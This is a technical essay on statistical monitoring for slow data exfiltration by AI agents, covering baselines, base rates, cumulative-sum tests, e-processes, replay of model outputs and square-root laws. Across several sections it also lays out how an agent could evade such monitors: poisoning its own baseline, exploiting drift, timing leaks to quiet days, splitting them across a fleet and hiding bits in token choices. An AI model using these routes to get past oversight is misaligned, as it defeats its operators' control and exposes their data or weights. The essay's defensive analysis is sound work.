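*Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) describes the simplest kind of baseline. The operator measures a quantity during normal operation, calculates its mean and standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical value lies from the mean), and sets an alert for values two or three deviations away. If the values are normally distributed, about 99.73% fall within three deviations. Only unusually high uploads suggest a leak, so the false-alarm rate is half of the remainder, 0.135%, or about one day in 740 if the operator measures daily totals.

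Before calculating anything, the operator has to make several choices.

| Choice | Example | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One agent, one task type, one destination | A narrower unit varies less, so smaller leaks stand out, but it has less training data |
| Time window | One day | A shorter window catches bursts sooner but gives more chances for false alarms |
| Quantity | Bytes uploaded | Adding downloads buries a small upload in unrelated variation |
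| Training period | 60 days | A short period gives a poor estimate of normal variation, and a long one may be out of date |
| Threshold | Three deviations above the mean | A lower threshold misses fewer leaks and raises more false alarms |

With an hourly window, the operator makes 24 comparisons a day instead of one, so the same threshold produces 24 times as many false alarms. An hourly window also makes slow leaks harder to detect. If the hours vary independently, a leak spread evenly over a day stands out almost five times as clearly in the daily total as in any one hour. With a daily window, however, a sudden theft can be a day old before anyone sees the alert.

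A narrow unit quickly runs short of training data. With only ten days of data, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%. If it is too low by that much, a threshold intended to be three standard deviations above the mean is actually only 2.3 above it, and the false-alarm rate is about eight times as high as planned. If the estimate is too high, leaks are easier to miss.

Beznosov also warns that the data may not follow a normal distribution. Upload volumes often don't, because uploads are very large on a few days. An operator can avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting the threshold at a percentile of past values, but a 99.9th percentile needs several thousand observations to be reliable.

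Another way to cut false alarms is to wait for several high values in a row. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which studies gradual drift in data other than network traffic, tried rules that required between 1 and 20 consecutive high values. It left the rule that required only one out of its regressions because it raised so many false alarms. But waiting also gives an agent time to finish a short leak.

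### A leak of 1 MB a day

Suppose an agent's daily uploads have a standard deviation of 20 MB, and the operator sets the alert at three standard deviations, or 60 MB, above the mean. If the agent starts to leak an extra 1 MB a day, its average daily upload rises by a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the chance of an alert on any day rises from 0.135% to 0.159%. The operator would wait more than 600 days, on average, for the first alert, which would probably have occurred even without the leak.

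Suppose the operator builds a separate baseline for one type of task, whose daily uploads have a standard deviation of only 1 MB. The same leak then shifts the daily figure by one standard deviation. The chance of an alert rises to 2.3% a day, so the average wait falls to about 44 days.

For a leak of L a day, a deviation of σ and a threshold of k deviations, the daily chance of an alert is

P(Z > k − L/σ)

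where Z is a standard normal variable. The table gives the results for k = 3.

| Leak per day | Deviation of 20 MB | Deviation of 1 MB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| 1 MB | 0.16% | 2.3% |
| 3 MB | 0.22% | 50% |
| 10 MB | 0.62% | Almost 100% |
| 60 MB | 50% | 100% |

The narrow baseline improves detection without adding false alarms, provided the agent does one type of task a day, because the operator still makes only one comparison. The gain comes from removing variation that the operator could have explained. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts:

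total variance = variance within task types + variance between their means

When the total variance is 400 (20²) and the variance within each task type is 1, differences between task types account for 399/400 of the total. The operator should take the task type from its own job queue, because an agent that labelled its own work could choose the label with the loosest threshold.

An agent that can estimate its own normal uploads can also leak on quiet days and stop on busy ones. On an average day, the wide baseline leaves it 60 MB of room below the threshold, and the narrow one leaves 3 MB. A threshold is therefore at best a loose cap on the leak, and an operator can use these figures to estimate how much data might leave without an alert.

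### Why most alerts are false

When intrusions are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this with a small computer installation that each day logs a million records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, two of them hostile. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

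Leaks by agents should be much rarer than that. Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor raises ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If there is one true leak a year and the monitor is certain to catch it, the chance that any given alert is real is

1 ÷ (1 + 3,650) ≈ 0.027%

If the monitor catches only half of such leaks, the chance is half as large. At 15 minutes per alert, analysts would spend more than 900 hours a year looking for that one leak. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1 in 3.6 million.

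Staff are unlikely to keep up that effort. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites research from power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

A slow leak touches many sessions, which makes hostile sessions more common but each alert weaker evidence of a leak. In the example with the 20 MB standard deviation, an alert is only about 1.2 times as likely on a day with the leak as on a day without it (0.159% against 0.135%), so an analyst learns almost nothing from one. With the 1 MB standard deviation, an alert is about 17 times as likely on a day with the leak.

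The same arithmetic makes a lack of alerts look more reassuring than it is. If one session in 3.65 million is a leak, a session without an alert is almost certainly harmless, even if the monitor never catches anything. That confidence comes entirely from assuming that leaks are rare, which an operator who plans for an adversarial agent no longer assumes.

### Measured detection in name lookups

Researchers have measured slow exfiltration most thoroughly in DNS lookups. Malware can put stolen data in the domain name it looks up, and the query reaches whoever runs that domain. An operator can close this route to a sandboxed agent by resolving only names on the allowlist. The studies are still useful because they measure the tradeoff between catching slow leaks and raising false alarms.

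Tomić, Cvetanović and Tadić (2026), in *Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining*, trained a language model to judge the text of each DNS name. They used a 24-hour log from a Serbian internet provider and added traffic from known exfiltration tools. At a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the best version caught 99.3% of the malicious names. Sending data slowly doesn't help against such a detector, because it judges each name separately. But the test covered known tools, and the paper cites earlier work in which generated names that imitated harmless ones substantially reduced other detectors' accuracy.

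Malicious names also made up 5.7% of the test set, which is unusually high. If the 0.1% false-positive rate held there, about 98% of the alerts were real. In traffic with one malicious name in 100,000, about 1% of the same detector's alerts would be real.

Tomić and colleagues' detector caught slightly fewer malicious domain names when they first trained it on names collected from the web (98.0%) than when they skipped that step (98.5%). This is a reason for operators to be wary of using a baseline taken from someone else's network.

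The best measurements of rate thresholds are in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013), which estimated the most information that a machine's lookups could carry to one domain in a day. Flagging anything above 4 kB a day gave analysts in company networks one or two cases to investigate a week.

Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2017), in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, classified domains rather than users, because a network can block a suspicious domain more easily than a legitimate user. They trained a model on one day of queries from large public resolvers, then scored each domain every hour on its last six hours of traffic. With a limit of one false alarm per 50,000 domains, the model caught all four simulated leaks and wrongly flagged 18 domains in six days. Most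 of these belonged to security products that look up information through DNS. Two earlier methods, which examined short runs of queries, missed both of the slower leaks.

One of those "low throughput" leaks still sent three queries a second, imitating malware that stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. At 40 bytes or more per card, that is at least 10 MB a day, ten times the leak in the worked example. To save computation, Nadler and colleagues also ignored any domain with fewer than ten different subdomains in six hours. Such a domain could carry up to about 10 kB a day without the model ever scoring it, enough for hundreds of 32-byte keys.

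Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023) give the clearest measurement of the trade-off between low thresholds and false alarms, in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*. Their detector estimates how much distinct text goes to each domain in two minutes and raises an alert when that amount exceeds a fixed rate. They tuned it on queries from about 112,000 machines, choosing the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within a given limit.

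| Accepted share of harmless machines flagged | Slowest leak that triggers an alert | Same rate over a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 bytes per second | 60 kB |
| 0.1% | 5 bytes per second | 430 kB |
| 0.01% | 65 bytes per second | 5.6 MB |
| 0.001% | 275 bytes per second | 24 MB |

A leak of 1 MB a day averages 12 bytes per second, so it would trigger an alert with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1% but not at 0.01%. The most sensitive setting, 1%, is impractical on a large network because it would produce more than 40,000 false alerts a week.

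The thresholds are a safer guide than the detection rates that accompany them. The detector reportedly caught at least 92% of the infected machines even at the strictest setting. But one of the simulated programs sent a query only every 1.5 seconds. It would have needed more than 400 bytes per query to reach the threshold of 275 bytes per second, and a domain name can't exceed 255 bytes.

Ozery and colleagues also varied the window while holding the threshold at 10 bytes per second. In a public dataset with three malicious domains, a two-minute window flagged 41 domains and a half-hour window flagged 14, before they excluded any trusted domains. Both windows caught all three leaks, but the half-hour window missed one with a smaller memory. A longer window averages out harmless bursts, but it can also average out a short leak.

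On 13 days of real company traffic, the detector raised 17 alerts. Two were for genuine exfiltration through DNS, but neither was a theft. One came from a practice attack by a security company, and the other from a service that carries its customers' web traffic over DNS. The data had no labels, so nobody knows how many leaks the detector missed.

Ozery and colleagues exempted popular domains to reduce false alarms. This makes sense against malware that sends data to a domain the attacker has just registered. An AI agent that keeps to permitted services would send everything to the kind of domain they exempted, so their figures probably overstate what a similar threshold would catch in its traffic.

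### Why agent traffic is hard to baseline

The 20 MB deviation assumed in the worked example is realistic for an agent that does mixed work. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex with five models. Dividing its totals by the number of runs gives these averages, which include uploads and downloads.

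| Kind of work | Runs | Traffic per run | Connections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and data analysis | 516 | 65 MB | 40 |
| General questions | 1,014 | 16 MB | 88 |
| Scientific evidence | 853 | 10 MB | 50 |
| Operating applications | 315 | 47 MB | 219 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 74 MB | 132 |

Across the four harmless kinds of work, these averages have a standard deviation of about 21 MB per run. A baseline that mixes all four would have a standard deviation at least that large, even if every run of the same kind moved the same amount of data. It also matters whether a threshold measures data or connections, since coding moved the most data of the four but made the fewest connections.

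Separate baselines remove this part of the variation, and the traffic signatures in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* suggest that they suit agents. But runs of the same task also vary widely. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each coding task ten times with the same prompt and code, and the largest run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the smallest.

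When the largest of ten normally distributed values is 2.5 times the smallest, the standard deviation is roughly 28% of the mean. If network traffic varies as much as input tokens do, the deviation is nearly 3 MB for a task that averages 10 MB and about 18 MB for one that averages 65 MB. The 1 MB deviation is therefore realistic only for tasks that normally upload less than about 4 MB. An operator can get closer to 1 MB by measuring uploads to each destination separately, so that the agent's long exchanges with its model don't hide a small upload to a code host.

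Inferring the task from the traffic would not work well. The best of 13 methods that Li and colleagues tested identified the kind of work in only 73% of runs. The methods often misclassified scientific work as general questions, because both consist largely of searching and then writing an answer. Teams of agents add further variation. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, the task affected how many rounds of messages the agents exchanged, how large their requests were and how much they used tools in between.

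Li and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recognise malicious runs. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a monitor that never raised an alert would be right 90.4% of the time. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four of them recognised nearly all attacks on a web application but no attempts to write malicious code or escape a sandbox, which produce traffic similar to that of ordinary coding. None of the malicious tasks was a slow leak, which would probably be even harder to recognise.

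Several methods raised no false alarms in 189 harmless runs, but that is too few runs to show that their false-alarm rate is low. The true rate could still be as high as 1.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean up to 160 false alerts a day in an organisation with 10,000 daily sessions.

Any such measurement also goes out of date when the operator changes the model or its tools. Suppose an update raises normal uploads by 2 MB a day, and the old baseline has a standard deviation of 1 MB. Each agent's daily chance of a false alarm rises from 0.135% to 16%, so an operator with 1,000 agents would get about 160 false alerts a day instead of one or two. An update that reduces uploads is more dangerous, because it triggers no extra alerts and leaves more room for a leak under the old threshold.

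### An agent that trains its own baseline

Another weakness Axelsson lists is that an attacker can train a monitor that learns normal behaviour to treat hostile activity as ordinary. If an agent leaks 1 MB a day throughout the training period, the mean includes the leak, so the chance of an alert stays at 0.135% a day whatever the standard deviation.

Exempting known false alarms can also hide a leak. Ozery and colleagues ran their detector on a day of traffic that they presumed harmless and exempted every domain it flagged. This removes many false alarms, but if a leak was already under way that day, the exemption would permanently cover the domain it used. Someone should therefore investigate each flagged domain before exempting it.

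A baseline that updates itself can also drift. Suppose the operator updates the mean every day and gives the latest day a weight of one thirtieth. If uploads grow by 0.03 MB a day, the mean trails them by about 0.9 MB, which is less than one deviation in the narrow example. Alerts would occur on only about 2% of days, even though the agent would be uploading 11 MB a day more after a year. If the baseline were fixed at the start of the year, uploads would end the year 11 deviations above the mean.

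An agent that habitually uploads more than its task requires will widen its own baseline, even if it doesn't plan to, and this leaves room for a later leak.

A fixed baseline resists drift but becomes outdated when the model or tools change. A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed baseline and an updating one, and have a person approve any large gap between them. After a model or tool change, the operator can rebuild the fixed baseline from test runs in which the agent has ordinary tasks but no access to anything worth stealing. The agent could still pad its uploads during those runs, so the operator should also check whether the tasks account for the volume.

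### Whether slowness protects a leak

An agent can leak data slowly enough to stay below any fixed threshold, and Ozery and colleagues concede this about their own detector. On this view, a patient agent can always evade a volume alert.

The usual reply is that a slow leak requires the agent to keep its access for longer and make more transfers, which gives it more chances to slip. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) gives a small example. It reports tests of four detectors on traffic from an image file sent out through encrypted name lookups in several ways. The fastest transfers produced a single connection each, while the stealthiest produced 255. The weakest detector missed every fast transfer but flagged 18 of those 255 connections. Two stronger ones flagged 253 of them. In this case, the attempt to hide produced connections that even a poor detector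 could flag, although those flags are only useful if the detector rarely flags harmless traffic.

To see how far the reply holds for a volume threshold, suppose an agent tries to send out 100 MB and the operator uses the narrow baseline, with a deviation of 1 MB.

| Leak per day | Days needed | Expected extra alerts from the leak | Expected false alarms in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
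| 3 MB | 33 | 17 | 0.05 |
| 1 MB | 100 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 MB | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Slowing down from 3 MB to 1 MB a day removes most of the alerts, but slowing down further gains the agent less and less. For a very slow leak, the expected number of extra alerts approaches a fixed value:

0.0044 × payload ÷ deviation

The limit here is 0.44 alerts, however slowly the agent sends the data. Meanwhile, false alarms accumulate, so an analyst has less and less reason to think any one alert is real. With the 20 MB deviation, the limit is only 0.02 alerts, and the leak would almost certainly go unnoticed.

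The reply is therefore right about large payloads and narrow baselines. A leak of 0.1 MB a day would take almost three years, longer than most agents are likely to keep the same model, job and access. A single-day threshold also ignores the small excess on days without an alert, but tests that accumulate evidence over many days can use it. Neither the slow rate nor these tests protect a 32-byte key, which can leave in one transfer.

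## Adding up weak evidence over time

A leak too small to trigger a daily alert still adds to the agent's total uploads, and the total can reveal it. Suppose an agent leaks an extra d every day, while its ordinary daily uploads vary independently with a standard deviation of s. After n days the leak has added n × d to the total. The ordinary variation in the total has grown only to s × √n, because high and low days partly cancel. In standard deviations, the leak therefore stands out by

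(n × d) ÷ (s × √n) = d × √n ÷ s

The number of days it takes to reach five deviations is

n = (5s ÷ d)²

A leak of 1 MB a day takes 10,000 days, or 27 years, to reach five deviations if s is 20 MB. If the operator has a separate baseline for each type of task and s is only 1 MB, it takes 25 days. Five deviations is a strict standard. A harmless total exceeds it by chance about once in 3.5 million checks.

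The same formula limits how much can leave in a given time. If the total must stay within k deviations of normal, the most an agent can leak in n days is

k × s × √n

With k at 5 and s at 1 MB, the agent can take about 96 MB in one year and 191 MB in four years, so waiting four times as long only doubles the amount. Adding up the daily totals also makes a patient agent easier to catch than a daily threshold does. After 1,000 days at 0.1 MB a day, the total would be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected value.

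### Errors in the baseline

The formula assumes that the operator knows the agent's normal average exactly. An average estimated from m days of training data has an error of its own, and that error enters the total again every day. The leak then stands out by only

d ÷ (s × √(1/n + 1/m))

With 60 days of training data and s at 1 MB, the 1 MB leak takes 43 days to reach five deviations instead of 25. A leak below about 0.65 MB a day will typically never reach five, because it is too small to distinguish from an error in the baseline. With s at 20 MB, the 1 MB leak never exceeds 0.4 deviations, so the 27-year figure is too optimistic.

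Uploads on neighbouring days may also resemble each other, for example because one project lasts several weeks. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and halves with each additional day between them, the variance of a long total triples, and a test that would have needed 25 days of data needs about 75. Doubling the length of the training period may therefore help more than a cleverer test.

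### Cumulative-sum tests

An operator will want to check the total every day, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off whenever the total is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the value expected for harmless traffic. A single check then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With daily checks, the chance rises to about 19% over ten days and about 37% over 100 days. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, and Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, quote an early name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

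With a plain total, an agent can also upload less than usual for a month, then leak data equal to the shortfall without making the total look high.

A cumulative-sum test deals with both problems. Each day the operator takes the day's upload x, subtracts the normal average μ and a small allowance a, and adds the result to a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + x − μ − a)

The score can't fall below zero, so quiet days can't build up a negative balance that offsets later evidence of a leak. The allowance pulls the score down when nothing is wrong, and operators usually set it to half the smallest leak they want to catch. The alarm goes off when the score passes a fixed threshold.

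The table compares this test with a daily threshold of three deviations. It assumes that s is 1 MB, the allowance is 0.5 MB and the line is at 5 MB.

| Leak per day | Average wait, daily threshold | Average wait, cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 days | 940 days |
| 0.1 MB | 540 days | 420 days |
| 0.5 MB | 160 days | 38 days |
| 1 MB | 44 days | 10 days |
| 3 MB | 2 days | 2.6 days |

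The test's advantage over a daily threshold grows when the operator can tolerate fewer false alarms. Raising the line to 12 MB cuts false alarms to about one in a million days, and the test still finds the 1 MB leak in 24 days on average. A daily threshold with equally few false alarms would take about 31 years. The daily threshold catches sudden, large leaks at least as fast as the test does, so it makes sense to run both.

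The test is much less effective when the baseline is noisy. With s at 20 MB and one false alarm every 940 days, it takes more than 400 days on average to find the 1 MB leak, even with the line adjusted for the noise. An alarm would then be only weak evidence of a leak.

### E-processes

A cumulative-sum test eventually raises false alarms, and the operator can only choose how often. An e-process limits the chance that a harmless agent will ever trigger an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Ramdas and colleagues explain e-processes by describing a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. All the winnings go into the next bet, so the results multiply. No strategy can reliably make money if the claim is true, but a good one can make a great deal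 if it is false, so the gambler's wealth measures the evidence against the claim.

For an operator looking for a leak of one deviation a day, the best bet multiplies the evidence each day by

e^(z − ½)

where z is the number of deviations by which the day's upload exceeds the average. This factor averages exactly 1 when there is no leak. A day at z = 1.5 multiplies the evidence by 2.7, and a day at z = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.74, so after both days the evidence stands at 2.

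The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If traffic is harmless, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simple example: the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%. An alarm threshold of 200 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% over the monitor's whole life. The 1 MB leak reaches that threshold in about 12 days if s is 1 MB, and in nearly 12 years if s is 20 MB.

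The threshold of 1/α can be higher than necessary. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), an operator who commits in advance to a final date can sometimes use a lower threshold with the same guarantee. The guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that date, so this is a poor choice for monitoring an agent with no planned end date.

A simple e-process takes longer to detect a leak if the agent behaves well at first. A typical harmless day multiplies the evidence by about 0.6, so after a quiet month it has shrunk to less than a millionth. If a leak starts then, the evidence takes about another month to return to 1. A cumulative-sum test avoids this delay. With s at 1 MB, its daily step is the logarithm of the e-process's factor, but the score resets to zero whenever it would go negative. Resetting gives up the lifetime guarantee, but the test is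 still the better choice for an operator who expects an agent to change after months of good behaviour.

### Replaying a model's responses

Evidence accumulates fastest when ordinary variation is small, so a monitor works best on output it can predict almost exactly. A language model's responses can be nearly that predictable. The model assigns probabilities to the possible choices for each token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. The same model should therefore produce the same response when given the same prompt and seed.

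In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use this to look for stolen weights inside ordinary responses. They assume that an attacker controls the server that runs the model and has an outside partner who receives the model's responses. A separate system logs every prompt, response and seed, and a trusted server replays a random sample of them. The trusted server can check a finished response in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating it.

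The match is never perfect because computers round numbers and the order of calculations changes with the load on the server, so two nearly tied tokens can swap places. In the experiments, this noise left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. The verifier therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding noise caused each mismatch, and labels the token safe, suspicious or dangerous.

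Rinberg and colleagues define security through a game. The attacker receives a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and has to hide it in a response. A warden either flags the response or lets it through. The attacker wins if the response gets through and the attacker's partner recovers the whole string. A warden's policy is secure if it rarely flags honest responses and gives the attacker little better chance of winning than guessing the string would.

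A position where the verifier would accept any of N tokens can carry at most log₂ N bits, as can an agent's choice among N allowed web requests. The researchers added up these limits over responses to 500 prompts from real chat logs, using four open models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, they report that less than 0.5% of the information could still get out. That would slow a theft more than 200-fold, so stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one.

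This is a ceiling calculated for ordinary prompts, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker might find prompts that leave more choices open. The false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the abstract puts it below 1% and the list of contributions below 0.01%. At about 280 tokens per response, a 1% rate would mean nearly three false flags per harmless response, and a 0.01% rate would mean one in about 36 harmless responses.

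The guarantee also depends on an uncompromised verifier, logs that nobody can alter, a sampling process the attacker can't predict and no other way for data to leave the server. A more basic limit for AI agents is that the scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour, as Rinberg and colleagues note. The trusted copy would choose the same tokens, so the replay would match. Replay can expose an agent that has taken over the server, but not one that writes a secret into its normal output.

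### Pooling evidence across responses

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm, because a defender doesn't know how an attacker will spread a leak. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines them using an e-process that updates after each complete response.

Checking only whether a response contains a mismatch is almost useless, because between 41% and 87% of harmless responses contained one, depending on the model. The monitor therefore also considers how close the choice between tokens was. Rounding noise easily causes mismatches between nearly tied tokens but rarely causes one across a wide gap. The monitor uses seven gap widths and records, for each, whether a response contains a mismatch at least that wide. It keeps a separate running measure of evidence for each width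 and raises an alarm when the average of the seven reaches 200.

For each model, 125 harmless responses set the widths and another 125 measured how often each event normally happens. The monitor uses a cautious upper estimate of each rate, and the chance that any estimate is too low is at most 0.5%. Adding the 0.5% from the alarm line gives a 1% bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The bound holds only if the server was clean during calibration and the prompt mix, model, hardware and software stay the same.

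The researchers tested two attackers. Both control the server, but only one knows the seed, so it can tell where an honest server might also produce a mismatch. The researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting.

| Model | Without the seed: median responses before alarm | With the seed: highest rate tested, bits per token | With the seed: streams with an alarm at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
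| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

The monitor caught the less informed attacker in every stream and raised no false alarms. For comparison, the researchers tried an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' rule labels dangerous. It missed this attacker completely and went off in every harmless stream. The researchers chose this version of the alarm themselves, but it shows how poorly a single-token rule can work over 250 responses.

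The monitor's results against the better-informed attacker depended on the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produce three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the other two, which gives the attacker more cover. At the lowest rates tested, around 0.01 bits per token or less, the monitor caught at most 5.6% of streams on any model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that keeping the seed away from the part of the server that chooses tokens could force an attacker into the weaker position, but they don't assume the seed would stay secret once someone controls the whole server.

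More monitoring would not necessarily catch what 250 responses missed. With only 125 calibration responses, the cautious estimate of the normal rate of an event that never occurred among them is 5.6%, so evidence doesn't build up against an attacker that causes the event in fewer than about one response in 18. With 12,500 calibration responses and no such event, the estimate would fall to about 0.06%. As with the 60-day baseline, the data about normal behaviour limit what longer monitoring can detect.

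The researchers drew all 1,000 streams from the same 250 responses, so the absence of false alarms is much weaker evidence than it would be across 1,000 separate runs. Every attack stream carried hidden data starting with the first response, so none tested an attack that begins after a period of honest behavior. The monitor bets according to the average event rate since it started, so a long honest period would probably delay its reaction.

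### A key and a set of weights at the same rate

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the better-informed attacker went undetected at 0.0304 bits per token. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes about 8,400 tokens, or 30 responses of average length. The full test of 250 responses could have carried eight such keys.

Leaking 2 TB of weights would take about 530 trillion tokens, or 1.9 trillion responses. At roughly four bytes per token, a public service that sends out 3 TB of text a day would need about 700 days to send that many tokens, even if every response carried hidden data. If the thief could first compress the weights to 144 GB, the leak would take about 50 days. Nobody has tested whether the monitor would still miss the leak over so many responses.

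Even the less informed attacker, which the monitor catches every time, can leak a key before the alarm. At the rates the paper estimates, it would leak a 256-bit key in three to eight responses on three of the four models, before the median alarm. On the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, the alarm would usually come first. The estimates assume ideal use of the channel, so a real attacker would be somewhat slower. An operator who relies on this kind of monitor to protect weights still needs to keep keys off the server.

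### The square-root laws

The earlier limit of k × s × √n is a simple case of a square-root law. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes such a law for steganography, the practice of hiding data inside harmless-looking material such as images. An image with four times as many pixels can safely hide only about twice as much data.

The reason is the same as for daily uploads. Suppose hiding a message alters m of an image's n pixels, and each altered pixel is slightly more likely to have some property. The message shifts the number of pixels with that property in proportion to m, while chance variation in that number is proportional to √n. If m grows faster than √n, counting those pixels eventually detects the message almost every time, but if m grows more slowly, no test does much better than guessing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested four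 detection methods on messages and images of various sizes, and the results closely matched the law.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a similar law for radio, where the sender hides a weak signal in background noise. In n uses of the channel, the sender can send a number of bits proportional to √n while the watcher does little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the watcher detects the sender or the receiver can't decode the message reliably, even if the watcher only measures total power. The proof that √n is achievable assumes that the sender and receiver share a long secret.

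*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) gives the version closest to a flow log. Its watcher knows the normal average rate λ but can't tell who sent a packet. If packets arrive at random, a period of length T contains λT of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(λT). A watcher who only counts packets will almost certainly catch someone who adds many more than √(λT). On a link with a million packets a day, the standard deviation is 1,000 packets for one day and 10,000 for 100 days, so the share of traffic that can hide falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Real agent traffic is far more uneven than this model assumes, so more could hide in it. The theorem limits only the number of packets, so an operator should count bytes as well.

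Under these laws, a leak that takes a fixed share of the traffic, however small, is eventually detectable by a watcher who knows what normal traffic looks like. But the total that can leave undetected has no ceiling, because √n keeps growing. The laws also describe what happens as n becomes very large, and the agent may have leaked a short key long before then.

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, consider a watcher that first subtracts everything it can predict about the legitimate signal. They show that the amount that can hide is then proportional to the variance of what remains, however strong the original signal was. Separate baselines for each task and replays of a model's responses both subtract the predictable part of the traffic in this way.

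### If the sender knows normal traffic better

The square-root limit disappears if the sender knows exactly how normal traffic varies, because the sender can then choose messages that follow the same pattern and leave no excess to add up. The amount of data that can be hidden then grows in proportion to the traffic, and Ker notes that the message is undetectable. For one class of channels, *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) states that the square-root limit holds if no mixture of the signals produced by sending looks the same as silence. If such a mixture exists, a sender can use it and leave no statistical trace.

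Complicated data may be impossible to imitate perfectly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argues that in practice neither the hider nor the watcher knows the source of such data perfectly, and that perfectly secure hiding in digital media is unlikely. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) finds a parallel to the law for a watcher with imperfect knowledge.

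A watcher who can't track changes in normal traffic may do worse. Soltani and colleagues expect that if the normal packet rate varies and the watcher can't estimate its current value, the number of hidden packets could grow in proportion to the traffic. They left the proof to future work, but the 60-day baseline behaves the same way. A leak of 0.5 MB a day stays within the error of that baseline, so the agent can take twice as much by waiting twice as long.

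An agent has some advantages because it produces the traffic that the operator treats as normal and knows why it made each request, while the operator sees only the result. It could also hide information in choices it makes at random anyway, such as the order in which it reads several pages, without changing any average. The operator, in turn, has a longer history and controls the environment. An operator can rarely replay a whole network session, because outside servers change their answers, but can mask some of the agent's choices, as Lampson proposed, for example by fixing package versions or the order of routine downloads.

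## Combining records from many agents

Several agents can split a leak so that each sends only a little data for a short time. A fleet is all the agent instances that one organisation runs at the same time. If each of 1,000 instances sends an extra 1 MB a day, the fleet leaks 1 GB a day. At that rate, sending the 731 MB file from the Hugging Face incident would take about 18 hours, and sending 144 GB of compressed weights would take less than five months.

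The leak barely raises the number of alerts on individual agents. With the 20 MB deviation and the three-deviation alert from the earlier example, the fleet produces an average of 1.35 false alerts a day without the leak and 1.59 alerts a day with it.

Agents can also split a transfer among themselves instead of spreading it over time. One agent sending 1 MB a day needs 100 days to send 100 MB, which gives a cumulative test time to detect the transfer. A thousand agents can send the same amount in one day at 0.1 MB each.

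*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example in which the agents are the targets. Twenty compromised user accounts each make five attempts to persuade an agent to break its rules, and spread them over different agents. Each agent's dashboard shows a violation rate of about 1%, which looks like background noise, and no system adds up the hundred attempts.

### What pooling gains

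The operator can add up uploads across agents as well as across days, and the same arithmetic applies. If each agent's ordinary uploads vary independently with a standard deviation of s, a leak of d a day from each of N agents stands out in the fleet's total, in standard deviations, by

d × √N ÷ s

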